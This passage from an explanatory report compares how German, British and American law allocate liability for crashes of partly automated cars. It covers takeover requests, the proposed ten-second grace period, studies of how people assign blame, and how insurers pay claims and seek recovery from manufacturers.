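Under German law, the keeper of the car, usually its owner, must pay for any death, injury or damage that its operation causes, even if the keeper did nothing wrong. An injured bystander therefore does not have to establish who was at fault to claim from the keeper. The main exception is force majeure, an extraordinary event from outside. A fault in the car's automation does not normally count as one, according to *Autonomes Fahren* (2026), a paper by the German parliament's research service, the Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages.

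The driver is also liable unless they can prove they were not at fault. In an American negligence case, the injured person would have to prove that the driver was at fault.

German cars must have liability insurance, and the injured person can claim directly from the insurer. A pedestrian hit by a Level 3 car therefore does not have to prove a defect or show who was steering. The Key Largo victims had to prove much more, and Tesla's appeal was still pending more than seven years after the crash.

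The German Act usually limits compensation to €5 million for all the deaths and injuries in one event, or €10 million if the use of an automated function caused the harm. For property damage, the limits are €1 million and €2 million. The Miami jury valued the Key Largo losses at $129 million, although German courts award much less than American juries for pain and grief. The limits apply only to claims under the Act, so a victim who can prove negligence or a defective product may be able to recover more under other laws.

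If two cars collide, their keepers divide the loss according to how far each car caused it. A keeper can avoid sharing the loss by showing that even the greatest care would not have prevented the crash, but not if a fault in the car or a failure of its equipment caused the crash. So if software steers a car into the next lane, this counts against the car's keeper, even if the keeper was not in the car.

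An injured driver gets much less from these rules. The keeper is not strictly liable to a person who was operating the car, and the Act treats someone using an automated function as the driver. A person who was lawfully watching a film when the car hit a barrier under software control would probably have to sue the manufacturer and prove a defect, or rely on their own accident insurance.

The law requires Level 3 cars to record when the system was on and when it issued takeover requests, so that investigators can tell a driver's late response from a malfunction. Software faults are still hard to prove. A new European Union directive expressly treats software as a product and is meant to ease the burden of proof for very complex products. Member states must adopt it by December 9, 2026, but it covers only products that reach the market after that date, so it will not help someone suing over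 an older Level 3 car.

### How the car must hand over

German law accepts an automated function only if it complies with international rules or has European approval. For Level 3 motorway driving, the main rules are in *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023), issued by the United Nations Economic Commission for Europe, which sets vehicle standards for many countries. The regulation covers systems that keep a car in its lane at up to 130 km/h, up from 60 km/h in the original version. These systems may operate only on roads that ban pedestrians and cyclists and have a physical barrier between opposing streams of traffic. Card Sound Road, where McGee crashed, had pedestrians and no central divider.

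While the system is on, it does all the driving and has to manage its own failures. It must not cause any collision that is reasonably foreseeable and preventable. If it can safely avoid a collision without causing another, it must do so.

The regulation calls a takeover request a "transition demand", as British law does. Some requests follow from events the car knows about in advance, such as reaching its motorway exit. Others follow from events that are likely at some point but that the car cannot predict, including:

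- roadworks or missing lane markings
- bad weather
- an approaching emergency vehicle
- a load falling from a truck

When the car issues a takeover request, it must shut off any film or game on its own displays, but it cannot stop a film on the driver's phone. The car must also operate equipment such as the wipers, lights and demister so that the driver can see the road when taking over.

The car has to keep driving safely while it waits for the driver to take over. If nobody does, it performs a "minimum risk maneuver", stopping in a way intended to limit the danger to its occupants and other traffic. The car is commonly said to wait at least ten seconds before starting the maneuver, but it can start sooner after a severe failure, such as the loss of its brakes or power supply. Experiments on response times can test whether ten seconds is enough for someone absorbed in a film.

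The regulation has a separate rule for an imminent collision, defined as one that the car can no longer avoid by braking at less than 5 m/s² (about half a g). The system must then brake or swerve by itself, so a car that meets the rules should never respond to an emergency simply by handing control to the driver.

### Drive Pilot

Mercedes-Benz's Drive Pilot was the first Level 3 system approved under Regulation 157. In Germany it initially worked at up to 60 km/h. Since 2025 it has worked at up to 95 km/h, but only in the right-hand motorway lane, in normal traffic and behind another vehicle. It was an option on the S-Class and the electric EQS and cost about €6,000, according to the Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages. German registration figures do not show how many buyers chose it. The American version worked only in California and Nevada, at up to 40 mph, according to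 WardsAuto, and cost $2,500 a year, according to InsideEVs.

Under German law, the keeper of the car and the keeper's insurer pay the victim first, even if Mercedes's Drive Pilot was driving when the crash happened. Mercedes is liable if the system was defective, as it would be for defective brakes, and a driver who ignored a takeover request would remain liable too. Press reports around Drive Pilot's launch widely presented Mercedes as accepting legal responsibility for crashes that happened while the system was driving. WardsAuto likewise described Level 3 as a system in which "the vehicle assumes legal responsibility for driving". Both descriptions are misleading as accounts of German law, even if "the vehicle" means its manufacturer.

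Level 3 automation makes it harder to blame the driver. Tesla could tell the Hsu jury that its driver had agreed to watch the road, but Mercedes could not argue this about a Drive Pilot user who had not yet received a request to take over, because it had sold the car on the basis that the user could look away.

In January 2026 Mercedes said it would not install Level 3 systems in new cars for the time being, which press accounts attributed to high costs and weak demand. Cars with Drive Pilot, its Level 3 system, remain on German roads, so a German court may still have to decide how quickly a driver should have responded to a request to take over.

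### The British user-in-charge

Under Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, the government can authorize a car as self-driving only if it can drive itself safely and legally with nobody monitoring it. The car must drive at least as safely as a careful and competent human driver. A company, usually the car's manufacturer or software developer, must answer to the regulator for how the car drives.

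When a car that may need a human later in the journey is driving itself, the person in the driver's seat is the "user-in-charge", who is in a position to control the car but is not controlling it. The user-in-charge is not criminally liable for how the car drives itself. If the software speeds or runs a red light, the police refer the matter to the regulator, which can penalize the company and may eventually withdraw the car's authorization.

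The user keeps the immunity during a takeover request. The request starts a transition period, which must be long enough for the user to get ready to drive, and the car must keep driving safely until that period ends. A user who hasn't taken over by then loses the immunity, but the car must still be able to deal safely with a user who doesn't respond.

The user-in-charge must stay fit to drive and able to respond to a request to take over, so they cannot be drunk or asleep. Their immunity also doesn't cover duties unrelated to how the car drives, such as insuring it and making sure children wear seat belts.

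A German driver has no comparable immunity. If someone died, prosecutors could charge the driver and would have to prove negligence, and the driver would cite the right to look away in defence. The two laws would often lead to the same result, but the British user would know in advance that they were not criminally liable for the software's driving errors. Rafaela Vasquez would not have qualified for either country's protection, because Uber employed her to monitor the car.

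The British Act also lets the government reserve certain marketing terms for authorized cars, and makes it an offense for a business to promote an unauthorized car in a way likely to make users think it can safely drive itself. California regulators spent more than two years on a case about Tesla's use of "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving". The British rule is meant to prevent the same kind of confusion, and a prosecutor does not have to find a driver who believed the advertisement and crashed.

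Most of this is not yet in effect. In June 2025 the government said it planned to bring the full Act into effect in the second half of 2027 and to allow pilots of driverless taxi and bus services from spring 2026. The Vehicle Certification Agency's guidance *Automated Lane Keeping Systems (ALKS) and Listing of Self-Driving Vehicles*, updated in May 2026, still describes the older system under a 2018 Act. A British driver who watches a film at the wheel today therefore cannot count on the immunity.

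### The British insurer pays first

Under the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, if an automated car causes an accident while driving itself, its insurer must compensate anyone who is hurt, including the person in the driver's seat. The injured person doesn't have to prove that the car was defective or that anyone was careless. The insurer can then try to recover the money from whoever was responsible, such as the manufacturer.

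The British rule is more generous than the German one to the person behind the wheel, who usually has the weakest claim. The insurer can reduce the payment if the injured person was partly at fault. It owes nothing to the person in charge of the car if the accident was wholly due to their negligence in letting the car drive itself when this was not appropriate. A policy may also exclude or limit cover for the insured person's own injuries if they made prohibited changes to the software, or failed to install an update that they knew, or ought to have known, was critical to safety.

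The insurer-pays-first rule applies only to cars on an official list. Under the 2018 Act, a car counts as driving itself when nobody is controlling it or has to watch over it. The Vehicle Certification Agency expects cars approved under Regulation 157 to meet that standard if the manufacturer designed the system for use in the United Kingdom, but it reviews each one. The manufacturer must provide evidence that the car can follow British traffic rules and that it has tested the system sufficiently in Britain. It must also explain how to download the record of who was driving and how long the car keeps it. No car sold to the public appears to have made the list so far, so the rule has had little practical effect.

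### A film, a request and four seconds

Suppose a driver is watching a film on the central screen of a Level 3 car travelling at 95 km/h in the right-hand lane of a German motorway. The vehicle ahead changes lanes and reveals a barrier around roadworks. The car issues a takeover request and stops the film. The driver looks up and tries to make sense of the road, but has not yet touched the controls when the car hits the barrier four seconds later.

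The car's own braking matters more here than the driver's reactions. At a speed of *v*, a car covers a distance of 4*v* in four seconds. The steady deceleration needed to stop within that distance is

*v*² / (2 × 4*v*) = *v* / 8

To stop before hitting a stationary barrier four seconds ahead, a car must brake at 3.3 m/s² from 95 km/h (26.4 meters per second), or at 4.5 m/s² from 130 km/h, the highest speed the regulation allows. Both rates are below the 5 m/s² at which the regulation treats a collision as imminent. A car that detected the barrier at that distance could therefore have stopped without emergency braking if the road offered normal grip. If it kept going and waited for the driver, it did not do what the regulation requires, and the driver's slow response is a weak defense for the manufacturer.

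The manufacturer would have a better defense if the danger had appeared after the request, for example if a truck had lost its load two seconds later. The driver's response could then matter more, but so could the fact that no human driver would have had much time to react either.

The driver's position in Germany would be fairly strong. They had a right to watch the film, and taking four seconds to look up and understand an unfamiliar scene hardly seems like culpable hesitation. Still, the driver must prove the absence of fault, and a log showing that they had slept through the previous ten minutes would probably defeat them. For Britain, suppose that the same thing happens on a motorway there, in an authorized car and with the 2024 Act fully in force:

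| Issue | Germany | Britain |
|---|---|---|
| Another motorist is hurt | Keeper's insurer pays, normally up to €10 million in total | Car's insurer pays |
| The film-watcher is hurt | Probably no claim against the keeper, so must prove a defect | Car's insurer pays, less any reduction for the user's own fault |
| The film-watcher's civil liability | Liable unless they prove that they were not at fault | Insurer can try to recover from them only if they were at fault |
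| The film-watcher's criminal liability | Prosecutors must prove negligence | Immune for the way the car drove, because the transition period had not ended |

The result is less certain if the driver grabs the wheel in the third second and swerves into another car. A German court would ask whether a careful person might have done the same with so little time to think. In Britain, someone who steers is controlling the car and is no longer the user-in-charge. The ordinary rules for drivers would then apply in principle, but a court would have to consider the situation the software had left the driver in. The 2018 Act also covers accidents that an automated car only partly caused, so the insurer would probably still have to pay.

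A much longer delay would weaken the driver's legal position in both countries. A driver still watching a film on a phone 15 seconds after the request would struggle to show that they took over without undue delay, and in Britain the immunity would probably have ended. But a car that followed the regulation would already have been slowing to a stop by then, so a crash at full speed would still suggest a fault in the system.

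### Why a Level 2 driver gets none of this

Neither the German permission to look away nor the British immunity would apply if the same driver had been watching the same film in a Level 2 car. Germany grants the permission only for a system that can recognize when a human needs to drive and alert them with enough time to take over. A system that can fail without warning needs someone to watch it all the time. Autopilot alerted McGee only 1.65 seconds before impact, and it gave Huang no warning of the barrier.

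The British test leads to the same answer, because a Level 2 car needs an individual to monitor it. Separate United Nations rules, published on EUR-Lex, the European Union's legal database, cover driver control assistance systems. They treat these systems as Level 2 and able to perform only part of the driving task.

German law would still protect an injured bystander fairly well, because the keeper's strict liability does not depend on the type of software, although the usual limit of €5 million would apply. The driver would have almost no chance of proving that they were not at fault. In Britain, the bystander would have to show that the driver was negligent, but this would be easy, and the driver's compulsory insurance would pay. The driver could be prosecuted for careless or dangerous driving and, if hurt, would have no claim under the 2018 Act.

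The law has good reason to treat the two drivers so differently, because a Level 2 car depends on its driver's attention to stay safe. But the dividing line also gives manufacturers a lot of control over who bears the risk. Under the German Act, the manufacturer must formally declare that its car meets the conditions for automated driving. If it makes no such declaration and tells its customers to supervise, they keep the full duties of a driver, however well the software performs.

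A Mercedes S-Class owner using Drive Pilot may watch a film in slow motorway traffic. InsideEVs reported that its American replacement, MB.Drive Assist Pro, can also drive on city streets, but the driver has to keep their eyes on the road and both hands on the wheel. Drivers using the newer system have less legal protection.

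## How many seconds a driver needs, and the proposal for a ten-second rule

Neither the German nor the British law specifies how many seconds a driver has to take over. A court judging a driver's response would therefore need evidence of how long people take. If a careful person needs six seconds, a driver who crashed four seconds after the request did nothing wrong. Researchers have timed takeovers for more than a decade, and their results range from under two seconds to almost half a minute, partly because they have timed different things.

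### From touching the wheel to understanding the road

When a car signals its driver to take over, the driver has to look up, put down whatever they are holding, reach the controls, work out what the traffic is doing and decide how to respond. Many experiments measure the time until the driver first steers or brakes, but a driver may do that well before understanding the situation.

In a 2019 meta-analysis of 129 takeover studies, Bo Zhang and colleagues found an average takeover time of a little under three seconds. Drivers took longer if they were holding a device or doing something that occupied their eyes, and using a phone usually involves both. They were faster when the situation was urgent and when they had already done a takeover in the same experiment. They also responded faster to a sound or vibration than to a purely visual alert, the only kind McGee got in the Key Largo crash.

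Drivers who respond quickly do not always respond well. In 2013 Christian Gold and colleagues gave drivers in a simulator either five or seven seconds' warning of a hazard. Drivers with five seconds reacted sooner but generally made worse decisions. Luo's quick but partial braking near Tongling may be another example.

Eriksson and Stanton (2017), in *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles*, studied drivers who were in no danger, because earlier research had concentrated on emergencies. They put 26 people aged 20 to 52 in a simulator at 70 mph, with and without a distracting task, and asked them to take over at random intervals of 30 to 45 seconds. According to Claims Journal's *Secondary Tasks Delay Takeover Time in Automated Vehicles* (2017), the drivers took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds. At 70 mph, a car travels about 195 feet in 1.9 seconds and half a mile in 25.7.

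Eriksson and Stanton criticized designers for relying on average takeover times. Courts should be wary of averages too, because many careful drivers are slower than average. But the slowest time in Eriksson and Stanton's experiment is a poor measure of how long a driver needs in an emergency. Nobody in the experiment had a reason to hurry, so the times show how long people chose to take.

Drivers need longer to understand what is happening on the road than to reach the controls. Some researchers have suggested that about seven seconds may be enough for a safe takeover. Others have found that drivers need at least 15 seconds before they watch the road ahead as much as in ordinary driving. Drivers can also be confused after a handover about whether they or the car are in charge. The essay *Level 2 Automated Vehicle Safety* estimates that a supervising driver whose mind has wandered can easily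 take tens of seconds to understand the situation again.

Simulator results may overstate the delay. In some tests on real roads, people rode in cars that seemed automated but had a hidden human driver. They responded faster than people in simulators, and faster still after several rides. But these tests may understate the delay, because volunteers know they are being tested and few have spent months commuting in a car that hardly ever needed their help.

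Most of these figures are also measured from a takeover request. Safe-D (2021), a US transport research program, ran a simulator experiment on silent failures because it saw a gap in the research on them. A driver who gets no alert must first notice that something is wrong, so times measured from a request are of little use in judging how long Huang needed, because his car made no request.

A manufacturer can therefore cite an average takeover time of three seconds to argue that a driver who took eight was careless, and the driver can cite the 15 seconds it takes to watch the road normally again. Both figures may be accurate, and a jury would have to choose between them in each case.

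### Treating the computer as a driver

William Widen, a law professor at the University of Miami, and Philip Koopman, a specialist in automated vehicle safety at Carnegie Mellon University, want legislatures to settle the question in advance. In *The Awkward Middle for Automated Vehicles* (2023), they argued that existing law is inadequate because these systems deliberately leave part of the driver's job to a human. They thought that courts working out the rules case by case would be slow and might reach different answers in different states.

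The proposal in Widen and Koopman's *Liability Rules for Automated Vehicle* (2024) starts by treating the software as a "computer driver" that can be negligent. This is a legal fiction because nobody can collect damages from software, and the manufacturer would be liable for the negligence. Under their draft statute, the computer driver is negligent if it fails to match the care expected of an attentive, unimpaired human driver in similar circumstances.

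A car that ran a red light would then be negligent for the same reason as a person who did, and the victim would not need an expert to find the mistake in the software. In *Written Testimony of Dr. Philip Koopman* (2023), Koopman told Congress that product liability, which the Key Largo plaintiffs had to rely on, should be a last resort.

The next step is to decide which of four modes the car was in. The company is responsible in testing mode, the human driver in conventional mode, and the manufacturer in autonomous mode. The difficult one is supervisory mode, in which the car steers but relies on a person for some part of safety. Koopman explained on the Center for Auto Safety's podcast, in *Part 2 with Philip Koopman and William H. Widen*, that this mode covers both Level 2 and Level 3.

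Three rules divide responsibility in supervisory mode. The car must monitor its driver effectively, and the driver must intervene when it is reasonable to expect them to know that they should. Koopman (2023), in *A Liability (Duty of Care) Approach for Automated Vehicles in Three Parts*, called these two the key rules. The third is a grace period during the handover, in which the driver cannot be at fault as a matter of law, so a judge would not let the jury assign them any percentage of blame for that period.

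The grace period usually proposed is ten seconds. *Level 3 Automated Vehicles and Criminal Law* (JURIST, 2023), also by Widen and Koopman, used that figure as an example, taking it from UN Regulation 157, which no American state had adopted. On the podcast, Koopman argued that the period could not be zero, because a car could then drive toward a cliff, hand over control a tenth of a second before the edge and leave the human to blame.

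### A handover of two, six or fifteen seconds

Suppose a Level 3 car is travelling at 62 mph toward a stopped truck while its user reads messages. The car issues a takeover request but does not slow down, and hits the truck. As in the Key Largo crash, a driver needs about 320 feet to react and stop.

| Time from request to crash | Distance covered | Ordinary negligence | Ten-second grace period |
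|---|---|---|---|
| 2 seconds | 182 feet | User almost certainly not at fault | User not at fault |
| 6 seconds | 546 feet | Jury decides | User not at fault |
| 15 seconds | 1,364 feet | User probably at fault | Jury decides whether the user should have acted in the last five seconds |

In the two-second case, the computer driver was negligent if an attentive human driver would have avoided the truck. If the truck was in plain view for eight seconds, an attentive human would have avoided it, so the manufacturer pays and the user owes nothing. The grace period changes little here, because even someone who braked hard the instant the request came would barely have stopped in time. Ordinary negligence law ought to reach the same result, although a jury might not.

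If the truck had instead swerved into the lane one second before the request, even a careful human might have hit it, and neither the computer nor the user would be at fault. The rule protects the user from blame, but it does not automatically make the manufacturer liable, and an injured person might have to sue the truck's driver.

In the fifteen-second case, the car covers about 455 feet in the five seconds after the grace period ends, so a user who began to react within 11.5 seconds of the request could still have stopped. A jury could blame someone who was still reading. It could also blame the manufacturer, because a careful human driver who could not cope with the road ahead would have slowed down long before then. The jury would divide the loss between them by percentage.

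The ten-second rule makes the most difference in the six-second case, where the user could have spent two seconds finishing a message and still stopped. Under ordinary negligence law, the manufacturer would argue that the user was careless to take longer than that, and experts would disagree about how quickly a reader can respond. The rule ends that argument. If an injured user has a $10 million loss in a state that bars recovery for anyone more than 50 percent at fault, the rule could decide whether the manufacturer pays $10 million or nothing.

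### Where the rule fits badly

The obvious objection to a ten-second rule is that it rewards inattention. If drivers carry no blame for the first ten seconds, they have less reason to look up at the first chime. A driver who looked up after two seconds, saw a truck ahead and did nothing would be as blameless in law as one who never had a chance to stop.

Widen and Koopman accept some of this drawback in return for certainty. Koopman argued in a 2022 blog post, republished with Koopman (2024), *Time to Formally Define Level 2+ Vehicle Automation*, that blame is a weak deterrent and cannot give ordinary people superhuman reactions. Users also have a strong reason to look up regardless of the law, because a crash could injure them. The objection is better as a criticism of the proposal's absolute wording. A statute could withhold protection from a user who clearly saw the danger and chose to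 do nothing, though lawyers would then argue about what each user saw.

A harder case is the user who grabs the wheel after three seconds and swerves into another car. If taking control ended the grace period, users who tried to help would be worse off legally than those who sat still until the tenth second. The protection should therefore cover clumsy early attempts to drive as well as slow responses.

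The grace period has no effect if the car never issues a takeover request. Huang's car steered toward a barrier without issuing one. The other two rules would have to decide such a case, and they support different outcomes. Huang had corrected the same fault twice before, so a jury could find that he should have known to intervene. But he had been playing a game while Autopilot steered, and the car's monitoring did not stop him.

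Koopman's essay on Level 2 suggests separating these cases into limitations, which an ordinary driver understands and can comfortably manage, and misbehavior, such as a sudden swerve, which the driver may not be able to correct in time. A car that never detects traffic lights has a clear limitation, but one that stops for nearly all of them is arguably more dangerous because its driver cannot tell which light it will miss. The distinction is useful, but many owners would say that Autopilot's left turn in Mountain View was both a limitation and misbehavior.

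The rule could also give Level 2 manufacturers a reason to design systems that don't give late alerts. A late alert would start a period in which the driver could not be at fault, but without an alert the driver would still have the ordinary duty to intervene. The computer driver standard reduces this incentive, because a careful human would not have driven into the hazard with or without a warning. But it would work best if the law also treated a missing warning as evidence of negligence.

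The published descriptions of the ten-second rule also fit driver overrides less well than simple late warnings. Koopman defines a computer driver by its sustained control of the steering, so a car remains in supervisory mode while the driver's foot sets the speed. On that definition, McGee's Tesla still had a computer driver at 62 mph, and so did the car in Katy if its software was still steering. A person who chooses the speed should be responsible for it, and no handover has taken place for a grace period to cover.

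Most people can touch the controls within ten seconds, but some need longer to understand the road. A user who was asleep or absorbed in a film could be one of them. A car at 130 km/h covers 361 meters in ten seconds. Koopman has himself written that safe takeover does not depend on "a single ten second threshold", and that a car may have to keep itself safe for "10 seconds, 30 seconds, maybe longer sometimes".

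These remarks are consistent with the proposal if the ten seconds are a minimum. A user who crashed after 12 seconds would not automatically be at fault, and could still argue that a reasonable person needed longer. JURIST raises the possibility of the car putting its user in an unrecoverable position, where even ten seconds would not help. The minimum is easier to defend at Level 3 than at Level 2, because a Level 2 user has agreed to watch the road.

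Koopman wants regulators to move that boundary by treating a Level 2 car that can make turns at intersections, including one running Tesla's FSD, like a Level 3 car. He argues that people supervise reliable software badly. The argument is persuasive, but reclassifying a car does not enable it to detect its own failures. The rule would therefore have to require earlier warnings as well as protect the people who receive them.

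### Whom people blame when both drivers fail

The grace period matters more if jurors tend to blame the human when the software has also failed. *Blaming humans in autonomous vehicle accidents* (Awad, Levine and colleagues, 2018) tested this with short written stories in which a car killed a pedestrian. In the first study, each car had a main driver and a backup driver whose job was to correct the main driver's mistakes. Either could be a human or a machine. The 786 American participants rated, from 0 to 100, how much each driver was to blame and how much each had caused the death.

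In one type of story, the main driver was heading for the pedestrian and the backup failed to intervene, so both had erred. The researchers combined the ratings for blame and causation:

| Who was driving | Main driver's score | Backup driver's score |
|---|---|---|
| Human, with human backup | 74 | 74 |
| Human, with machine backup | 78 | 53 |
| Machine, with human backup | 57 | 73 |
| Machine, with machine backup | 68 | 69 |

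The third row is closest to Autopilot. The human backup scored 73, about the same as a human backing up another human, while the machine scored 57 instead of 68. Sharing control therefore made people blame the machine less, but it did not make them blame the human more. A second study of 779 people found the same pattern, with the machine scoring 60 with a human backup and 76 when it drove alone.

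Participants were not lenient toward machines in general. When a backup driver wrongly swerved into a pedestrian whom the main driver would have missed, a machine scored 84 and a human 87. Participants also did not think the machine was less competent than the human. In a third study, of 973 people, the car had to hit either one pedestrian or five, and the difference between humans and machines disappeared, so the result may not extend to every kind of crash. The Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Semi-Autonomous Cars* reported on the later published version, which included almost 5,000 people and again found more blame for human drivers.

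Awad and colleagues concluded that juries might let manufacturers off too lightly and that federal regulation might be needed to make shared-control cars safer. The verdict for Tesla in Hsu fits the prediction about juries. The Key Largo verdict fits it only in part, because jurors put most of the blame on McGee but also chose to punish Tesla. Those jurors had heard weeks of evidence about strikeouts, advertising and missing data, none of which was in the few-line stories used in the study.

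The stories also didn't include how much time the backup human had before failing to act, so they cannot show whether people would forgive someone who had only two seconds. More direct evidence came in 2022, when Niek Beckers and colleagues found that people blame drivers of partially automated cars even for crashes that the drivers could not reasonably avoid.

That finding supports a fixed grace period because it suggests that a jury may not make enough allowance for a late warning. But in 2023 Siming Zhai and colleagues found that people held humans less responsible as automation increased, partly because they thought the humans had less control. Jurors who see a second-by-second timeline may therefore judge more fairly than people reading a short story. In 2024 the same researchers found that people still gave some responsibility to occupants of fully automated cars, partly because they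 expected them to foresee possible harm.

Yamazoe and Yamaguchi (2026), in *Acceptance and Responsibility Attribution Toward Autonomous Ambulances Across Driving Conditions*, brought these studies together and added a small survey. They asked 34 staff at one fire station in Himeji, Japan, who would be most responsible if a self-driving ambulance crashed, and told them to assume that nobody on board had to steer or use the pedals. Even so, 21 chose the crew for a crash on an ordinary trip, eight chose the driving system or its manufacturer, and five chose the fire department. For a crash on an emergency trip, 19 chose the crew.

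The 18 people who chose the crew both times gave it about 85 percent of the responsibility on average. They were judging operational responsibility, not legal liability, and were not told how the crash happened or whether the crew could have intervened. Fire service staff may also hold their own profession to a higher standard than jurors would hold a commuter. One respondent said they would not use automated driving at all if the driver could be held responsible for a crash while it was on.

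## How insurers pay first and recover later

Few crashes reach a jury. In most cases, an insurance adjuster decides who was at fault and an insurer pays. In Britain, the insurer of a listed self-driving car must pay first, regardless of who was at fault. American law has no such rule for driver assistance, but the driver's insurer usually pays first anyway because a supervising driver is the easiest person to blame.

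### From the crash to the payment

Suppose a Level 2 car runs a red light and injures a cyclist. In 33 states, the cyclist would normally claim on the driver's bodily injury liability cover, which pays for injuries that an at-fault driver causes to others. The other 17 have no-fault systems, in which each insurer first pays a limited amount for injuries to people in the car it covers, according to *2015–23 Mazda advanced driver assistance systems* (2025), from the insurer-funded Highway Loss Data Institute (HLDI).

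The adjuster assigns fault under traffic law, using the police report, photographs and witnesses. If a Level 2 car ran a red light, the law treats the driver as having run it. The software's role does not affect the cyclist's claim against the driver, so the adjuster may never ask about it.

The insurer then pays up to the policy limit. In most states, an insurer that unreasonably refuses to settle within the limit can owe the whole judgment. Insurers therefore have a strong reason to offer the full limit early when a claim clearly exceeds it, which helps explain why drivers have so often settled before the manufacturer goes to trial.

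Only then might the insurer turn to the manufacturer, relying on two rights. Subrogation lets an insurer that has paid a claim take over its customer's right to recover the money from another party at fault. Contribution lets someone who has paid more than their share of a loss recover the excess from another liable party. An insurer that has paid the cyclist needs both, because it uses subrogation to take over the driver's right to contribution.

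### A $300,000 loss and a $100,000 policy

Suppose the cyclist sues both the driver and the manufacturer. A jury values the loss at $300,000 and, like the Key Largo jury, assigns 67 percent of the fault to the driver and 33 percent to the manufacturer. The driver's share is $201,000 and the manufacturer's is $99,000, but the driver's policy covers only $100,000.

| | Each party owes only its share | Joint and several liability |
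|---|---|---|
| Driver's insurer pays | $100,000 | $100,000 |
| Manufacturer pays the cyclist | $99,000 | $200,000 |
| Driver still owes | $101,000 to the cyclist | $101,000 to the manufacturer |
| Cyclist receives if the driver has no savings | $199,000 | $300,000 |

If the driver can pay, everyone ends up in the same position under both rules. If the driver can't, the cyclist loses $101,000 under the first rule and the manufacturer loses it under the second.

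Many states mix the two rules. California, for example, makes defendants jointly liable for medical bills and lost wages but not for pain and grief. An early settlement can also change how much the manufacturer owes. If the driver's insurer had settled for $100,000 before trial, some states would subtract the driver's full 67 percent share from the cyclist's claim, leaving $99,000 to collect from the manufacturer even under joint liability.

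The driver's insurer recovers nothing in either column. It paid $100,000 towards the driver's $201,000 share, so it has not overpaid and has no right to contribution. Under joint liability, the manufacturer instead has a claim for contribution against the driver.

### Why small claims stop at the driver

The insurer could recover something from a smaller loss. Under joint liability, if it pays a loss of *L* up to a limit of *P*, the excess it can claim from the manufacturer is

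(the smaller of *L* and *P*) − 0.67 × *L*

The insurer's claim is largest when the loss equals the policy limit. With a $100,000 policy, the insurer would pay $100,000 and could claim $33,000. A larger loss increases the driver's share but not the insurer's payment, so the claim shrinks and disappears at a loss of about $149,000.

So an insurer could recover at most $33,000 on a $100,000 policy, before legal costs. Tesla put its expert fees in the Hsu case at about $209,000, more than six times as much. The insurer would need its own experts to prove a defect, and it might lose. A subrogation lawyer warned in Claims Journal that the work has moved from asking who had the right of way into the "exponentially more expensive world of product liability."

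Another obstacle is that in many states, a driver who settles can seek contribution only if the settlement also ends the victim's claim against the other party. A badly injured cyclist would be unlikely to give up a claim against a car company for $100,000 from the driver's insurer.

Many states do not allow a product liability claim for damage that a defective product does only to itself, so an insurer that has paid to repair the driver's own Tesla is left with a warranty claim. The insurer of a blameless victim, such as the owner of a parked car, has a stronger legal claim against the manufacturer. But it has little reason to pursue that claim, because it can collect from the driver's insurer without hiring an engineer.

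Insurers can also have trouble getting evidence. Axios' *Insurers weigh who to blame when a self-driving car crashes* (2025) described access to vehicle data as one of the biggest hurdles for insurers, and crashes in which drivers and cars pass control back and forth as especially hard to assess. Insurers can make this worse themselves, because they often declare a car a total loss after a serious crash, and the wreck may then be sold or scrapped with its computer inside. In Insurance Journal's *Digging Into Tesla’s Liability in Crash Case* (2025), the lawyer Mike Nelson advised Tesla owners to ask their insurers to keep the car until someone has established what happened.

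Larger policies, such as those covering delivery fleets, could make recovery worthwhile. At the same 67 to 33 split, an insurer that paid out a $1 million policy could recover up to $330,000. An insurer with many claims over the same software fault could also spread the cost of experts across them. Claims Journal's *Subrogating Automated Driving Systems and Autonomous Vehicle Failures* predicts that automation will leave fewer minor collisions and a larger proportion of catastrophic ones, which would make cases worth pursuing more common.

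### Half price while the software steers

Insurers have usually charged the same for a mile in a Tesla whether or not FSD, its driver-assistance software, was steering. In January 2026 the New York insurer Lemonade launched a policy that cuts the charge per mile by about 50 percent while FSD is on. The policy started in Arizona and was available in six states by November 5, according to Lemonade's investor updates. In October Lemonade extended it to Teslas with an older computer, Hardware 3. The discount for those cars is 30 percent, according to Kavout's *Is Lemonade’s Autonomous Car Insurance a Game Changer for LMND*, and it applies in Arizona, Colorado and Tennessee.

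With the owner's permission, Lemonade connects to the car through a Tesla data service and sees which miles FSD drove. It also adjusts its prices for the software version. Lemonade bases the size of the discount on Tesla's own statistics, which it gives as 52 percent fewer crashes with FSD overall, 14 percent fewer on highways and 63 percent fewer on other roads. A commuter who uses FSD mainly on the highway therefore gets half off for miles on which Tesla reports only a modest improvement.

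Those statistics are disputed. Grieve's *This Auto Insurer Is Offering a '50% Discount'* reports that outside analysts told Reuters that Teslas on FSD travel about three times as far between crashes as typical cars, not ten times as Tesla claimed. Even the lower figure would justify the discount if the comparison were fair, but the typical American car is older than a Tesla and has less crash-avoidance equipment.

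The discount is also smaller than it sounds, because it does not apply to the base premium. Grieve described a quote that an Arizona driver posted online, with a base premium of $98.64 plus about 10 cents per ordinary mile and 5 cents per FSD mile. If that premium covers a month and the driver covers 1,000 miles, the bill is $198.64 without FSD and $148.64 if FSD drives every mile, a saving of 25 percent. Bryant Walker Smith, a University of South Carolina law professor who studies automated driving, called the discount "marketing" and compared it to a shop doubling the price of cereal before halving it.

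Lemonade's customers are still legally the drivers, and Lemonade tells them that their cover works the same way with FSD on, including help with a lawyer if someone sues them. Its pricing also suggests that it doesn't expect Tesla to pay a large share of its claims. If FSD roughly halves the number of crashes and Lemonade halves the charge per mile, the charge per expected crash hardly changes. An insurer that expected Tesla to pay a third of its liability claims could offer a bigger discount. This inference is rough because the charge per mile also covers damage to the customer's own car, and Lemonade's chief business officer told Grieve that the company sees the discount as an investment in winning customers.

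Lemonade calls its product Autonomous Car insurance, but its president, Shai Wininger, said the 50 percent figure reflected how much better a driver does with the technology, not how well the technology drives alone (Recamara, 2026, *Lemonade expands Tesla FSD insurance to Colorado*).

If Lemonade wanted to recover the cost of a claim from Tesla, it would have better records of which miles FSD drove than most insurers have. But its product depends on Tesla's continued cooperation, which gives it a reason not to sue.

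### Whether any carmaker accepts the bill

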